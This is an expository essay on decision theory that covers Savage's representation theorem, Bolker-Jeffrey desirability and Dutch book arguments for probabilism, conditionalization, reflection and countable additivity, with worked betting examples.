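Savage called a simplified model like the umbrella table a small world. Nobody can list states in enough detail to settle everything that matters, so the outcomes in a small world are themselves uncertain prospects. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) illustrates this with another of Savage's outcomes, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer may get cramp and may then drown, so how good the swim is depends on how likely cramp and drowning are.

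Savage recognized that preferences in a small world could satisfy all his postulates and yet yield probabilities different from those of a more detailed model. He thought this was unlikely in practice, but admitted that he had no workable test for it.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 how easily it can happen, using bets in two currencies. In a simple version of their example, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow. An agent who values money in proportion to its amount is indifferent between winning $1 if the rate is 100 and winning $1 if the rate is 200. If we treat dollar amounts as the outcomes, Savage's method gives each rate a probability of 1/2.

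Now we describe the same preferences in yen. A prize of 100 yen is worth $1 if the rate is 100, but only 50 cents if the rate is 200. The agent is therefore indifferent between winning 100 yen if the rate is 100 and winning 200 yen if the rate is 200. If we treat amounts of yen as the outcomes, the probabilities must be 2/3 for the rate of 100 and 1/3 for the rate of 200.

| | Rate of 100 | Rate of 200 |
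|---|---|---|
| Probability if dollars have constant utility | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability if yen have constant utility | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Equally good prizes, in dollars | $1 | $1 |
| The same prizes, in yen | 100 | 200 |

Neither description violates any postulate, and both predict the same choices. We might prefer the dollar version if the agent shops in America, but that is information about why it values money, which its ranking of acts doesn't contain.

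The general reason is a line of algebra, which Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, sets out. For any other probability function Q that gives every state a positive probability,

P(s) × u(x) = Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s)] × u(x)

We can therefore replace P with Q if we also multiply the utilities in each state s by P(s)/Q(s). All the products stay the same, and so does every preference. P3 doesn't prevent this, because it requires only that the agent *order* outcomes the same way in every state, and the scale of the utilities can still vary. One could even represent all of Savage's agents as having the same beliefs and differing only in what they want. Hence the probability function in Savage's theorem is unique only if we assume each outcome has the same utility in every state, and we can't infer from preferences over acts whether it does.

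In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann gave another example. A man's wife needs a dangerous operation, which he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He would still rather bet $100 on her survival than on a coin toss, because he would enjoy the money less without her. Savage answered that he could contemplate the wife dying, medically speaking, and yet being restored to her husband in good health. Like the omelet, this would take a miracle, and it is hard to see how anyone's attitude towards it could be good evidence of what the man believes about the operation.

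These changes affect utilities less than they affect probabilities. Baccelli observes that in every state the agent doesn't rule out, the outcomes keep their order, and so do the differences between them. If going from wet to dry is a bigger gain than going from carrying an umbrella to having free hands, it remains so however we rescale the states. The changes are mainly a problem for statisticians who wanted to use the theorem to define a person's degrees of belief by their willingness to bet.

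### Preferences over propositions

Savage's theory also requires states that don't depend on what the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a smoker who cares about how long they will live and is deciding whether to quit. Lifespans can't be the states, because smoking changes their probabilities. The states might instead be different ways the smoker's body is disposed to react to smoke. But to choose suitable states, we have to know which facts the agent considers independent of its acts, so we need to know some of its beliefs before we can begin to derive them.

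The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided this in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by using propositions for everything. "It rains", "I take the umbrella" and "I take the umbrella and it rains" all have both a probability and a desirability, which is Jeffrey's name for utility. An act is simply a proposition that the agent can make true. Desirability measures how welcome it would be to learn that a proposition is true, and the rule for two propositions A and B that can't both be true is

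Des(A or B) = [P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

In Broome's example, "I swim" can be true with cramp or without it. If the chance of cramp given a swim is 0.1, and swimming has a desirability of −20 with cramp and 10 without, then "I swim" has a desirability of 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7. The desirability of swimming with cramp is in turn an average over drowning and not drowning, and so on without end, so no proposition has to be a final outcome.

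The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in the 1960s. The propositions must be closed under "and", "or" and "not", apart from impossible ones, which the agent doesn't rank. The collection must also be atomless, meaning that every proposition divides into more specific ones. (We can always add how some further coin toss comes out.) Preferences over the propositions must be complete, transitive and continuous in a suitable sense, and must satisfy two further axioms:

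- Averaging: If A and B can't both be true and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" lies strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, it is also indifferent between either of them and "A or B".
- Impartiality: Suppose A and B can't both be true and the agent is indifferent between them. Take some C that is incompatible with both and better or worse than both. If the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", it must remain indifferent when any other proposition incompatible with A and B takes the place of C.

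Averaging is much weaker than independence because the agent's beliefs fix the probabilities of A and B within "A or B", while independence applies to mixtures in any proportion.

An example from Konek shows the purpose of impartiality. Blue and red pay nothing, while green and brown pay £100. Suppose blue has a probability of 0.3, red 0.1 and green 0.2. Learning "blue or green" leaves a 40 per cent chance of the money, and learning "red or green" leaves a chance of about 67 per cent. The two would be equally good news only if blue and red were equally probable, and the same would be true with brown in place of green. Impartiality requires this test of equal probability to give the same result whichever of the two paying colours is used.

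Jeffrey admitted, "The axiom is there because we need it". Broome notes that the same is true of Savage's P4. We find P4 plausible because we already think a bet should be worth the probability-weighted average of its payoffs, which is part of what the theorem was supposed to establish.

### One ranking, several probabilities

Bolker's theorem guarantees a probability function and a desirability function that fit the agent's preferences, but usually there are many such pairs. Suppose X has a probability of 1/2 and a desirability of 1, and not-X has a desirability of −1. Now multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + Des/2, and divide its desirability by the same number:

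| | P | Des | New P | New Des |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| not-X | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |

The new probabilities still sum to 1, and "X or not-X" still has a desirability of 0, since 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × (−2) = 0. For every proposition, probability times desirability is unchanged, and the new probability is the old one plus half that product. The old probabilities and these products both add up across incompatible propositions, so the new probabilities do too, and the averaging formula still holds. The ranking also stays the same, because Des/(1 + Des/2) rises with Des. The only condition is that 1 + Des/2 must be positive for every proposition, so every original desirability must be above −2.

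If all desirabilities are below 2, we can instead use 1 − Des/2, which gives X a probability of 1/4 and not-X a probability of 3/4. So the agent's preferences don't even determine which of the two it considers more likely.

Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, illustrate this with an academic, Eve, who is waiting to hear whether a journal will reject her paper, ask for revisions or accept it. Suppose she considers these equally likely and gives them utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. Probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 give the same ranking of every possible piece of news if we raise the utility of a request for revisions to 3/4. In Samet and Schmeidler's terms, the second set of probabilities and utilities makes Eve more optimistic but also more content. She is more content because she gains less from moving from revision to acceptance, and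 this offsets the effect of her optimism on the ranking.

Savage gets a single probability function because his agent has to rank more things, including acts that assign any outcome to any state. Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions with the probabilities they already have. Samet and Schmeidler show that the probability function is again unique if we also know how Eve would rank the news after other possible acts, provided these rankings are consistent with each other in certain ways.

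Jeffrey's theory can recover uniqueness without importing Savage's acts. Let c be the factor that was 1/2 above. If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, every rescaling of this kind with a nonzero c makes 1 + c × Des negative or zero somewhere. The probabilities are then unique, and the desirabilities are unique up to scale and an added constant. This doesn't help much in practice, since nobody has found an intuitive description of the preferences that lead to unlimited desirabilities. James Joyce instead adds axioms for the agent's judgments about which propositions are more probable, and treats these judgments as basic. In the example, judging X and not-X equally probable rules out both alternatives. Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right to leave probabilities open without such judgments, because we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on preferences alone to fix a person's beliefs.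 The lack of uniqueness is more troubling for economists who accept only preferences as evidence.

### Agents that belong to the world they reason about

Recent work on agents as parts of the physical world has given Jeffrey's framework new support. Such an agent has beliefs about itself, including what it will do and what it will come to believe. A model of the agent should represent these beliefs without forcing it to rank things it considers impossible. In Savage's framework, the states leave out the agent's own act, so the agent has no probability for it, and the agent must rank acts it considers impossible, such as the miraculous omelet. Jeffrey's agent can give a probability to "I take the umbrella", and can leave anything it considers impossible out of its ranking.

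Samet and Schmeidler show why this matters when there is more than one agent. Suppose a grocer knowingly chooses whether to sell the cook a good egg or a rotten one. The egg's condition is then a state for the cook but an act for the grocer. The grocer, meanwhile, is unsure whether the cook will throw the egg away without finding out if it was rotten. A model of the two reasoning about each other needs states that specify what both of them do, and such states also determine the outcomes.

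Isaac Levi objected that an agent can't sensibly assign probabilities to acts it is still choosing between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz reply that such probabilities are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them.

Using desirability to choose also has a well-known problem. Suppose you and your twin each have to act nicely or nastily, without communicating. You get 5 if both are nice, 1 if both are nasty, 7 if only you are nasty and 0 if only your twin is. If your twin has a 0.9 chance of doing whatever you do, acting nicely has a desirability of 4.5 and acting nastily 1.6. But your choice doesn't affect your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get more by acting nastily. Broome accepts the objection to Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision, but thinks the theory gives the right answer as a theory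 of value, because it would be good news to learn that you were going to act nicely. Joyce keeps Jeffrey's propositions but uses a different rule for choosing between them, so the objection doesn't favour a return to Savage's framework.

A defender of Savage can reply that "act" and "state" are only labels. The acts can be anything the agent ranks, and the states can be whatever else determines the outcome, including facts about the agent. The agent can then have some beliefs about itself, but can't assign probabilities to the acts it is comparing. The framework still includes impossible acts, but Gaifman and Liu's result lets the agent ignore the worst of them.

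Jeffrey's framework has its own difficulties. People can choose whether to take an umbrella but not whether it rains, so much of the evidence for their preferences over propositions has to come from what they tell us. The averaging axiom also rules out any proposition with probability zero. If A is better than B and B has probability zero, "A or B" is exactly as good as A, but the axiom requires it to be worse. Bolker excluded such propositions, but some of them can be true. A dart thrown at a board will land on some exact point, even though each point may have had probability zero. And because the algebra of propositions must be atomless, the agent has to rank infinitely many of them, which is hard to require of an agent that is supposed to be a small part of the world.

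## Dutch books against incoherent credences

Savage and Bolker work back from preferences to beliefs, whereas a Dutch book argument takes the beliefs as given and shows what would happen if the agent bet on them. Suppose a walker has a credence of 0.51 both in rain and in no rain. If she prices bets by her credences, she will pay 51p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 51p for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. The tickets cost £1.02 together and exactly one will pay, so she loses 2p whatever the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same numbers. If both credences were 0.49, a bookmaker would buy the two tickets from her for 98p, and she would have to pay out £1.

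### The theorem and its converse

Credences in finitely many propositions obey the laws of probability if they meet three conditions. No credence is below 0. A proposition that is certain to be true has a credence of 1. If two propositions can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each (additivity). De Finetti's theorem is that credences that break any of these laws allow a Dutch book at the matching prices. The converse is that credences that obey them all allow no finite Dutch book.

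One can prove the theorem separately for each law of probability. For example, suppose a ball is to be drawn, and an agent has a credence of 0.3 that it will be red, 0.3 that it will be blue and 0.5 that it will be red or blue. A bookmaker sells the agent £1 tickets on red and on blue for 30p each, and buys a £1 ticket on "red or blue" from the agent for 50p. The payouts cancel whichever ball is drawn, so the agent loses 10p. De Finetti's proof is geometric, and *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* uses it to prove the theorem and its converse together.

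We can write the agent's credences as a list of numbers and treat that list as a point in space. Each possible case is also a list, with 1 for every true proposition and 0 for every false one. For "rain" and "no rain" the possible cases are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Credences obey the laws of probability exactly when they are a weighted average of these lists, as (0.6, 0.4) is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1). The coherent credences form the straight line between the two cases, and the walker's (0.51, 0.51) lies just off it. With three mutually exclusive outcomes, they form a triangle.

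A set of bets is a list of stakes, one for each proposition, with a negative stake where the agent sells. Its price is the sum of each stake times the agent's credence, and its payout is the sum of each stake times 1 if the proposition is true or 0 if it is false. If the credences are a weighted average of the truth values in the possible cases, the price is the same weighted average of the possible payouts. An average can't be higher than every number in it, so in at least one case the agent gets back what it paid or more. This proves the converse, that no set of bets guarantees a loss for an agent with such credences.

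Now suppose the credences c are not an average of the possible cases, and let c* be the closest point that is. We set the stakes to c − c*. No possible case has a higher payout at these stakes than c* would, because otherwise moving from c* towards that case would bring us closer to c. But the price at c exceeds the payout at c* by the square of the distance between c and c*, so it is higher than every possible payout. For the walker, c* is (0.5, 0.5), so the stakes are 0.01 on each proposition. Multiplying them by 100 gives the pair of £1 tickets we started with.

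The converse Dutch book theorem rules out only bets that lose in every case. Someone with a credence of 1 that it won't rain will pay £1 for a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry, which at best breaks even. (*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* states a stronger converse that would exclude such bets, but it holds only if every possible case has a positive credence.) In 1955 Abner Shimony used bets of this kind to argue that we should be certain only of what our evidence entails. His conclusion fits badly with conditionalization, the rule that one's credence in H after learning E equals one's earlier credence in H given E. An agent that conditionalizes becomes certain of each thing it learns, and will then accept a bet on it that can lose but can't win.

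### Do credences fix betting prices?

To get from the theorem to probabilism, the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability, one needs three further premises:

- Pricing: An agent with a credence of p in a proposition should regard £p as a fair price for a £1 ticket on it, whether buying or selling.
- Packaging: The fair price for several tickets together is the sum of their separate fair prices.
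- Defect: If an agent's credences make a set of bets fair, and the bets together lose in every case, the credences are irrational.

Pricing is false of many actual bets. People may ignore trivial stakes and fear large ones, and a bet on something nobody will ever find out is worth little at any odds. One could measure the stakes in utility instead of money, but Hájek (2008) points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that we usually define utility through a representation theorem, which already supplies the probabilities, so the Dutch book would be redundant.

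Brian Hedden rejects Pricing for a different reason. Agents already have a general rule for evaluating options, which is to maximize expected utility by their own credences, and this rule conflicts with Pricing when those credences are incoherent. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, illustrates this with Cináed, who has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain. Under Pricing, he should sell a ticket that pays £100 if it rains for £65, because he values it at £60. Under Hedden's rule, the sale is worth 0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8, so he should refuse.

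Hedden's rule also protects Cináed from the obvious Dutch book. He will not sell the ticket on rain for less than £75, or a £100 ticket on no rain for less than £25. If he sells both, he takes in at least the £100 he will have to pay out. The walker is safe for the same reason. Her credences in rain and no rain are equal, so she will pay at most 50p for either ticket.

Pettigrew replies that Hedden's rule leads some incoherent agents to choose badly without any book of bets. Suppose there are three possible cases. An agent has a credence of 0.7 in case 1, 0 in "case 2 or 3", 0.8 in "case 1 or 2", and 0 in case 3. It must choose between two options:

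| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 78 | 77 | 77 | 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 |
| Option B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 |

The agent chooses B, although A is better in every case. Pettigrew proves that, in choices like this, Hedden's rule always ranks the better option higher if and only if the agent's credences are a probability function multiplied by a positive constant no greater than 1.

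That leaves an agent whose credences are all, say, 0.9 times what they should be. Here Pettigrew brings back Pricing for one special case. Dima and Esther both have a credence of 0 in no rain, but Dima's credence in rain is only 0.01, while Esther's is 0.99. By Hedden's rule both should pay up to £100 for a £100 ticket on rain, but it seems reasonable for Dima to refuse to pay £99. If Pricing is right about Dima, it also applies to someone with a credence of 0.9 in a certain truth and 0 in its negation. That person will sell a £100 ticket on the truth for £90 and is sure to have to pay out the £100. This is the weakest step in the reconstruction, because multiplying every credence by 0.9 doesn't change which option has the highest expected utility. An agent who sticks to Hedden's rule will therefore choose exactly as a coherent agent would.

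Pettigrew's simpler reply is to let agents follow either rule, so that credences would be irrational if they even permit a sure loss. In support, he notes that Hedden's rule can contradict itself. Suppose Cináed now has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but 0.2 in each of windy and calm rain and 0.3 in each of windy and calm dry weather. If he must choose between equally priced bets on rain and on no rain, then under Hedden's rule he should bet on rain if he uses the first two credences and on no rain if he uses the other four. Hedden blames the credences for this contradiction and keeps the rule.

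### Are bets that are fair singly also fair together?

Frederic Schick objected to Packaging in 1986 on the grounds that bets can interfere with each other, so that a set of them is worth more or less than the sum of its parts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either of two bets, but not $4 on both. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes a bet on her good mood less valuable. Measuring stakes in utility would not help with this case. Nor can we leave such cases out, because probabilism is meant to apply to credences in every proposition.

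Even when bets don't interfere with each other, an agent need not value them together at the sum of their separate prices. After paying 51p for the ticket on rain, our walker may notice that adding the ticket on no rain would guarantee her a total payout of exactly £1, and offer only 49p for it. If the bookmaker accepts, she breaks even whatever the weather, though her credences in rain and no rain are still both 0.51.

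Packaging is also uncomfortably close to the law it helps to prove. A ticket on red and a ticket on blue together pay exactly what a ticket on "red or blue" pays. Insisting that the first two prices add up to the third is almost the same as insisting that the credences do. A defender can reply that adding prices is very plausible for someone who cares only about money, values each extra pound equally, and faces bets that don't interfere with each other. That seems right, but then the argument depends largely on the plausibility of Packaging and rather less on the sure loss.

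### Does a possible loss show a defect?

Few people ever meet a bookmaker who knows their credences, and anyone who does can refuse to bet. Hájek compares the Dutch book argument to a warning not to visit Venice because one might die painfully there. Staying away rules out such a death, but that is a reason to stay away only if the danger is likely enough.

Hájek also observes that incoherent agents can be offered sure gains. If a bookmaker *buys* the two tickets from our walker at 51p each, the walker receives £1.02 and pays out £1. More generally, reversing every bet in a Dutch book turns the sure loss into a sure gain, which Hájek calls a Czech book. Agents with coherent credences never find a Czech book among bets they regard as exactly fair. If the possibility of a sure loss were a reason to be coherent, the possibility of a sure gain would seem an equally good reason to be incoherent.

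His solution is to consider favourable bets as well as fair ones. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in no rain will buy both tickets at 49p each, for a sure gain of 2p. So coherent agents can also make sure gains when someone offers them, but they never accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. This removes the symmetry, but it doesn't prove that incoherence is bad for any particular agent, since an agent surrounded by generous bookmakers might still profit from it.

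For this reason many defenders treat the loss as a symptom of inconsistency, and the bookmaker as a way to dramatize it. On this reading, which Brian Skyrms attributes to Ramsey, our walker's mistake is that she values the same thing in two ways. The pair of tickets is certain to pay £1, but she prices it at £1.02 when it comes in two parts. She is inconsistent even if she never bets. This reading works best for additivity. Someone who has a credence of 0.9 in Fermat's Last Theorem, because they haven't heard that it has been proved, will sell for 90p a ticket that is bound to cost them £1. But they needn't have valued the same thing in two ways. They have failed to recognize a logical truth, which we could call irrational only by a standard that no human meets.

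Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, objects that this inconsistency is one of preference. A creature with beliefs but no preferences could be more confident that it is raining than that it is raining or snowing. Its beliefs would be defective, and it would be odd to locate the defect in the bets it would make if it began to want money. Christensen proposes that a credence *sanctions* certain odds as fair, meaning that it would justify them, other things being equal, whether or not the agent ever cares about betting. If a set of credences sanctions odds that anyone could exploit by reasoning alone, the credences themselves are defective. He later restricted the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value each pound equally, and then extended the conclusion to everyone else.

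Colin Howson and Peter Urbach argue that incoherent credences are inconsistent in the ordinary logical sense. They identify a credence with the odds an agent considers fair, so someone with incoherent credences considers odds fair that can't all be fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample to this identification. Someone may know that a formula is either a logical truth or a contradiction without knowing which. A credence of one half in the formula seems reasonable, but they know that 50p can't be the fair price of a ticket that pays £1 if the formula is true, because the ticket is certain to pay £1 or certain to pay nothing.

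Patrick Maher replied that neither proposal removes preferences from the argument. Howson and Urbach call a bet fair if it gives neither side an advantage, but advantage is hard to explain without saying what the parties want. The Encyclopedia similarly objects that simple agents' losses come from their credences and their desire for money together, so we can't conclude that the credences alone are at fault. Maher thinks we should abandon Dutch books and argue for probabilism from a representation theorem.

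Wolfgang Schwarz answers the complaint about simple agents by imagining, for any incoherent agent, a second agent with the same credences who cares only about the money from the deal at hand. Offered the right bets, this second agent is sure to lose money despite trying to make as much as possible. Wanting money is not incoherent, so the fault must be in the credences. This is a good reason to blame them if we accept that the second agent will take the bets. Hedden would deny that the agent will, since someone who maximizes expected money with our walker's credences would never pay 51p for either ticket. The inconsistency reading avoids the objections about absent bookmakers, but it still relies on Pricing and Packaging.

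### A Dutch book over time

The laws of probability constrain credences at a single time. David Lewis devised a Dutch book for conditionalization, which Paul Teller published in 1973. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.6 in H given E, but will move to 0.5 in H on learning E. A bookmaker who knows this can offer three bets, each fair by the agent's credences at the time:

1. Before anyone knows whether E is true, the agent buys a £1 ticket on H for 60p, on the understanding that the bookmaker will refund the price if E is false.
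2. At the same time, the agent buys a ticket for 5p that pays 10p if E is true.
3. If the agent learns E, it sells a £1 ticket on H for 50p.

| Gain or loss in pence | E false | E and H true | E true, H false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on H, refunded if E is false | 0 | +40 | −60 |
| Ticket on E | −5 | +5 | +5 |
| Later sale of a ticket on H | no sale | −50 | +50 |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The agent buys a bet on H at 60p and sells it at 50p, losing 10p if E is true. The side bet spreads this loss evenly, so the agent loses 5p whether or not E is true. If the agent were going to move to 0.7 instead, the bookmaker would reverse the bets. Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent who plans to conditionalize is safe from such a strategy. This result also requires the agent to obey the laws of probability, because otherwise an ordinary Dutch book could be made against them.

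The bookmaker has to choose the side bet before learning what the agent will do. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker can do this only if the agent has settled in advance on a particular departure from conditionalization. Suppose the agent has no plan, learns E, and ends up with a credence of 0.5. The bookmaker could not have known which bets to offer, although Hájek notes that they might have hit on them by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that the argument counts at most against *planning* to update other than by conditionalization. Even an agent with no plan can be vulnerable if it assigns a definite probability to a particular departure, since the bookmaker can add a bet that pays off if the agent does something else.

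Christensen doubts that Lewis's argument reveals the same fault as an ordinary Dutch book. The odds an agent considers fair today may conflict with those it considers fair tomorrow, but a husband's odds may also conflict with his wife's, and a bookmaker could profit from the couple without either being irrational. Skyrms and Brad Armendt answer that the conflict exists from the start, between the agent's present credences and its present commitment to a rule. Christensen replies that one can have the rule without the matching attitude to bets. He might be disposed to become confident of a friend's success on hearing that the friend is trying to quit smoking, but it doesn't follow that he would now bet on that success, conditional on the attempt. Howson, in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, also considers Lewis's argument weaker than the one for the laws of probability.

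Isaac Levi and Maher raised a different objection, that a sophisticated agent would see the loss coming and refuse the early bets. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, replied that the bookmaker can still win. In the example, if the agent refuses the early bets but will still sell H for 50p on learning E, that future sale has an expected value of 0.5 × (50 − 60) = −5p by its present credences. Taking the early bets insures the agent against its own future behaviour by turning an expected loss of 5p into a certain one. If the bookmaker adds a penny for taking them, the agent should accept, and will lose 4p for sure. Maher answered that accepting a sure loss is irrational only if some available alternative dominates it, and refusing the early bets doesn't, because the later sale could then cost the agent 50p. This defends the agent's choice of bets, but the agent is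 still going to make a sale that is unfavourable by its present credences.

### What the agent might learn

Dmitri Gallow has shown that Lewis's theorem also needs the assumption that the propositions the agent might learn are mutually exclusive. Without that assumption, an agent who conditionalizes can be the one who loses.

In the Monty Hall problem, for example, a prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, will tell her either that it isn't behind door 2 or that it isn't behind door 3. Both statements are true if it is behind door 1. Her credence in door 1 begins at 1/3, and conditionalizing on either statement raises it to 1/2. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from her that pays £1 if the prize is behind door 1 for about 33p, then sell it back for 50p after the host has spoken, so she loses about 17p wherever the prize is.

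The usual diagnosis is that she has left out part of her evidence, because she has learned which statement the host made, and the host makes only one. If she conditionalizes on that, and the host chooses at random when both statements are true, her credence stays at 1/3. Gallow argues that agents can't always repair their evidence in this way. He concludes from this that one can't hold both that sure losses are irrational and that rational updating depends only on one's earlier credences and the evidence received.

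Lewis's bets also assume that whatever the agent learns is true. But an agent may become certain of E when E is false, for example by misreading a thermometer. Michael Rescorla proved a version of the theorem that allows for such mistakes. In our example, the bookmaker can buy back both early tickets at the agent's new prices. If the agent has become certain of E, the tickets on H and E are worth 50p and 10p to it. If it has become certain that E is false, the ticket on H is worth its 60p refund and the ticket on E is worth nothing. Either way the agent gets back 60p for tickets that cost 65p, and nobody has to find out whether E is true. Rescorla also proved a theorem and its converse for evidence with an initial probability of zero, such as an exact temperature.

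Sometimes experience makes us more confident in E without making us certain of it. For these cases, Jeffrey's rule keeps the credences in H given E and given not-E fixed, and averages them, weighted by the new credences in E and not-E. If the credence in H is 0.6 given E and 0.2 given not-E, and a glimpse through fog raises the credence in E to 0.8, the new credence in H is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. Armendt constructed a Dutch book against agents who adopt in advance a rule that conflicts with Jeffrey's.

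### Trusting one's future self

Van Fraassen extended Lewis's method to an agent's opinion of its own future beliefs. His reflection principle is that, for any proposition A and any later time t,

P(A, given that my credence in A at t will be r) = r

This is attractive for ordinary learning. If E is as likely as not, Jeffrey's agent has a credence in H of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 before finding out about E. This is the average of the two credences it might move to, weighted by how likely each is. The contestant's 1/3 is not such an average, since both credences she might move to are 1/2, so the bookmaker could profit without a side bet. The Dutch book for reflection is Lewis's with "my credence in A will be r" in place of E. If the agent's credence in A on that supposition is above r, it buys a bet on A now, conditional on the supposition, sells it later at r, and pays for a side bet.

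Unlike conditionalization, reflection has clear counterexamples. Christensen imagines someone who has just taken a drug that will convince him within the hour that he can fly, but have no other effect on his mind. If he now has a credence of 0.01 in being able to fly and knows he will soon have 0.99, a bookmaker can buy from him a bet that pays £1 if he can fly for 1p, then sell it back for 99p, so he is sure to lose 98p. But to avoid the loss by satisfying reflection, he would have to be confident *now* that he will be able to fly, because of a belief he knows the drug will cause.

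William Talbott's example involves ordinary forgetting rather than a drug. A woman is 99 per cent sure that she had spaghetti last night, and she did. She eats spaghetti about one day in ten, and expects that in a year she will have forgotten the meal and have a credence of 0.1 that she had spaghetti on that date. To satisfy reflection, she would have to doubt now that she had spaghetti last night, because she expects to forget it.

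Christopher Hitchcock replies that the bookmaker in Talbott's case has an unfair advantage. By next year the woman must also have forgotten the first bet, or she could work out from it what she ate, so only the bookmaker remembers how to complete the strategy. His reply doesn't apply to the drug case, because the drug leaves the victim's memory intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia also questions his reply, because whether someone's beliefs are inconsistent shouldn't depend on what a bookmaker knows.

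Rachael Briggs instead distinguishes between Dutch books that reveal incoherence, where the agent's own evaluations conflict, and those that reveal self-doubt, where the agent expects to have beliefs that it does not now trust. The present evaluations of the man who took the drug don't conflict. He thinks the ticket is nearly worthless, knows he will overpay for it in an hour, and would be glad if someone took his wallet until the drug wore off.

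Briggs counts violations of conditionalization as incoherence. The Encyclopedia objects that she doesn't define the term precisely, and that Lewis's argument applies only to agents who adopt a deviant rule in advance. Her distinction can also put agents who make the same bets into different categories. Suppose two people have a credence of 0.6 in H given E, and know that their credence in H will be 0.5 after they learn E. One regards 0.5 as the right response to E, which conflicts with the 0.6. The other expects to underrate E because they will be tired when they learn it. Both lose 5p to Lewis's bookmaker, but only the first has a reason to revise their current beliefs.

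## Infinitely many events and infinitely many bets

The Dutch books against incoherent credences used finitely many bets, and they support only finite additivity, which covers finitely many propositions at a time. Countable additivity, which most of modern probability theory assumes, extends the rule to infinite sequences of mutually exclusive propositions. Andrei Kolmogorov made it an axiom in 1933 and considered it essential to the theory, but *On rereading Savage* (2021) quotes him admitting that "it is almost impossible to elucidate its empirical meaning".

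De Finetti's test case was a lottery with one ticket for every natural number, in which exactly one ticket wins. Suppose an agent considers every ticket equally likely to win. If its credence in each were one in a million, its credences in the first two million tickets would add up to 2, but they can't total more than 1. Any other positive number leads to the same problem. So its credence in each ticket must be 0, although it is certain that some ticket will win. Finite additivity allows this, but countable additivity forbids it, because the credences in all the tickets would have to add up to 1, and a sum of zeros is 0.

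One way to construct such credences is to look at the share of a set among the first n tickets as n grows. The even numbers get 1/2, the multiples of ten get 1/10 and every finite set gets 0. Some shares never settle down. The share of numbers that begin with the digit 1, for instance, keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9. But one can prove, using the axiom of choice, that there are values for these sets that preserve finite additivity. (*On rereading Savage* questions whether finite additivity helps with the lottery, on the grounds that a uniform distribution can cover only finitely many integers. This is a mistake, since the construction covers all of them.)

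### A bet on every ticket

An agent with credence 0 that a ticket will win regards $0 as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it does, so the agent will give the bet away. If a bookmaker takes one such bet on every ticket, the agent receives nothing and must pay $1 whichever ticket wins.

The method works against every violation of countable additivity. By finite additivity, the agent's credence in "one of these is true" is at least the sum of the credences in the separate propositions, so a violation can occur only if it is greater than that sum. The bookmaker can then profit as in the finite case, by selling the agent a bet on "one of these is true" and buying a bet on each proposition from the agent.

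*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2004) describes a version where every bet is strictly favourable, which avoids the objection that giving away a bet is only barely acceptable to the agent. God is about to pick one of infinitely many planets, and the angel Gabriel considers them all equally likely. For each planet n, Satan offers to pay Gabriel $1/2ⁿ if God doesn't pick it, and Gabriel must pay $2 if God does. Gabriel accepts every bet, wins less than $1 in total and loses one bet for $2, so he is sure to end up more than $1 poorer.

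De Finetti did not accept that this makes the credences irrational. His definition of coherence covers only finite sets of bets, and no finite set guarantees Gabriel a loss. He also objected to what countable additivity would force the agent to believe. If credences add up to 1 across all the tickets, almost all of that total must go to a finite number of them. With credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the agent is over 99 per cent confident that one of the first seven tickets will win. Other credences may require more tickets to reach 99 per cent, but a finite number is always enough. In a finite lottery, the laws of probability let an agent consider the tickets equally likely or not, and de Finetti saw no reason why a rule of consistency should require unequal credences when there are infinitely many tickets. Savage likewise knew of no argument for requiring countable additivity.

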